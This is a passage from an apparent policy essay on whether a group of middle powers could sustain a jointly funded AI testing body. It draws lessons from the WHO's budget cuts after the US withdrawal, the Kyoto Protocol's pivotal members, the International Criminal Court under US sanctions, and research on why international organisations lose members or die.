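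Voluntary contributions, rather than members' dues, made up 83 per cent of the WHO's revenue in 2025, and donors had earmarked most of that money, according to Think Global Health. The United States had paid for about half of the tuberculosis programmes and three quarters of the work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, so its departure left gaps in the funding for those areas. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that Switzerland, the host country, pledged an extra $80 million for 2025 to 2028, while Germany and Britain were cutting their aid. The Gates Foundation is now the largest single funder, mainly because the United States has left.

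Other funders did not replace most of the American money, and the WHO shrank. It expected to have 7,360 staff in June 2026, down from 9,401 in January 2025, and it stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health. By May 2026 it had raised 90 per cent of its reduced base budget, but it was still short of $420 million for regular work and $553 million for emergencies during an Ebola outbreak (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*).

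Pledges also took time to become payments. A funding appeal that began in 2024 raised $3.8 billion in pledges, or 53 per cent of its target. WHO African Region's *Financing, ownership and partnership* reports that, among the 22 African countries that took part, 48 per cent of pledges had become usable money, up from 12 per cent in July 2025. It describes this gap between political promises and budgets as the most consistent failure in comparable health funds.

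Snidal argued that followers will contribute once a leader stops paying for everything. The WHO's members did so to a degree, and only Argentina has announced that it will follow the United States out. But they replaced only a small part of the lost funding and accepted less of the good the WHO provides. A testing body that had never depended on American money would avoid such a sudden loss, but it would have less spare capacity. The WHO could lose more than a fifth of its staff and still work, while a team of 100 testers might be too small to produce a trustworthy result after a similar cut.

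### What Kyoto asked of its members

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had joined, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36.1 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also stayed out. That left 61.8 per cent, so any remaining country with more than 6.8 per cent could block the treaty by itself.

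Japan had 8.5 per cent and Russia 17.4. Both had become pivotal members because the United States was absent, and they used that position to bargain. In 2001 the other countries granted them generous credit for carbon that their forests absorbed, and Russia's allowance almost doubled. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. Being pivotal gives a state a reason to join, as the models predict, but it also lets the state demand concessions.

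Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the protocol's first round, from 2008 to 2012, formally complied. Nine of them emitted more than their allowance and had to buy credits. Others, especially in eastern Europe, had easy targets because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990.

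Canada was far above its Kyoto Protocol emissions target and withdrew in 2011, effective the following year. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. Japan and Russia remained members but took no targets for the second round, and Japan objected that the largest emitters had none. The amendment that set up the second round did not take legal effect until 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

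Kyoto thus seems to support the experiments in which people refused to contribute while others rode free, but cost probably mattered at least as much as fairness. In the earlier illustration, Canada's share of a £100 million testing budget was about £14 million a year. Twenty years of those payments would total well under a tenth of what Kent said Kyoto would cost. A government that objects to American free-riding on an agreement as expensive as Kyoto may therefore accept it in a much cheaper testing body.

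Testing could become more like the Kyoto Protocol if members promised to act on the results. If a government had to block a popular model, its own companies and hospitals would lose access while those in other countries kept using it.

### A court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court is the most direct test of whether many states can pay for a joint body without the United States, China and Russia. It opened in 2002 and had 125 members in 2025. Its budget that year was about €195 million, roughly two and a half times that of the British AI institute, and Japan pays the largest share. The three absent powers account for 44 per cent of dues on the WHO's version of the UN scale, so the court's members pay a much larger share of its budget than they would if every state belonged.

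Non-members have openly used the International Criminal Court, which its members fund. The UN Security Council asked the court to investigate crimes in Darfur in 2005 and in Libya in 2011. The United States and China, which are not members, abstained on the first request and voted for the second. Both resolutions left the cost to the court's members and voluntary donors, with the UN paying nothing. The members complained about this for years but kept paying.

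The United States has stayed out of the International Criminal Court and has also sanctioned its officials. President Trump authorised the sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and by the end of the year his administration had applied them to eleven judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze their American assets, bar them from the country and forbid Americans to provide them with services. According to Reuters, the court had already paid its staff three months' salary in advance as a precaution. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

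Most members have stayed in the court despite this pressure, and its funding has continued. Those that left or gave notice mostly had other reasons. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, after the court's prosecutors began examining killings by their security forces. Hungary announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting the Israeli prime minister, whom it had a duty to arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave too.

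An AI testing body would be much less provocative than a court that tries to arrest heads of government, so comparable sanctions seem unlikely. The departures from the court are more relevant, because governments left when its work threatened them, and its modest fee had little to do with it. A testing body might also lose members if it published a damning report on a member's leading company, such as France's Mistral. The court's dependence on American software is another warning, since a testing body would probably rent its computing power from American cloud companies.

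Like an AI testing body, the International Criminal Court depends on others to act on its findings. It has no police, and Mongolia, a member, let President Putin visit in 2024 without arresting him. The court has still lasted more than two decades, so members can evidently keep paying for a body whose decisions some governments ignore.

### Which members leave, and which organisations die?

Five cases are too few to show how common these outcomes are. *Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) records about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. Many of these organisations have had dozens of members for decades, so withdrawal is rare.

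Researchers tested whether states' withdrawals from international organisations were linked to domestic politics, the organisation's design or relations between states. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when other states had already left, and when fewer of the members were democracies. Nationalist governments, a popular explanation after Britain voted to leave the European Union, were not the main driver.

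Two of these results are encouraging for a testing body of middle powers, because most of the likely members are democracies and they would have chosen each other partly for their similar aims. The effect of earlier departures is more worrying, since one exit could prompt others even if the body could still fund itself. Argentina's decision to follow the United States out of the WHO fits that pattern. But these are statistical associations, and a shared cause, such as a war or a scandal, could lead several members to leave at once without any of them copying another.

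Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, examined 561 international organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she found that outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause. The organisations most likely to succumb were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

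A middle-power testing body would be new and small, so it would start with two of the three risk factors. Its founders could address the third by giving it a permanent staff and a headquarters instead of a rotating chair. The models in earlier sections favoured a small group because each member is pivotal and so has a reason to stay. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data suggest that such a group is also vulnerable to shocks, because it can't easily absorb the loss of a member. But some small organisations close because they have finished a narrow task or merged with a larger body, so their higher death rate overstates how often they fail.

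An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) judged only about 52 per cent of international economic organisations to be alive and working. Another 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. A testing body could end up like this if members paid enough to keep its office open but not enough to test the latest models.

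### The organisations that never opened

These five cases are a biased sample, because each body or treaty got far enough to leave a record, and failed proposals are much harder to find. Suppose governments seriously discuss twenty joint bodies, set up only five, and four of those last. Someone who studies the five will see an 80 per cent success rate, but a government deciding whether to back a new proposal has only a one-in-five chance of seeing it become a lasting body.

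The data on withdrawals and deaths have the same gap, because they cover only organisations that were founded. They help to predict what would happen to a testing body after it opened, but not whether four or five governments would agree to open one. In the models, the risk that everyone waits for everyone else arises at that founding stage.

Some failed attempts are on record. In 1948 more than fifty countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization. In 1950 the American government stopped seeking approval from Congress, and the other countries, nearly all of which had been waiting for the United States, abandoned the charter. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have set up inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. The remaining countries could have gone ahead among themselves, as the Kyoto Protocol's members did that year, but the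 negotiations collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectorate.
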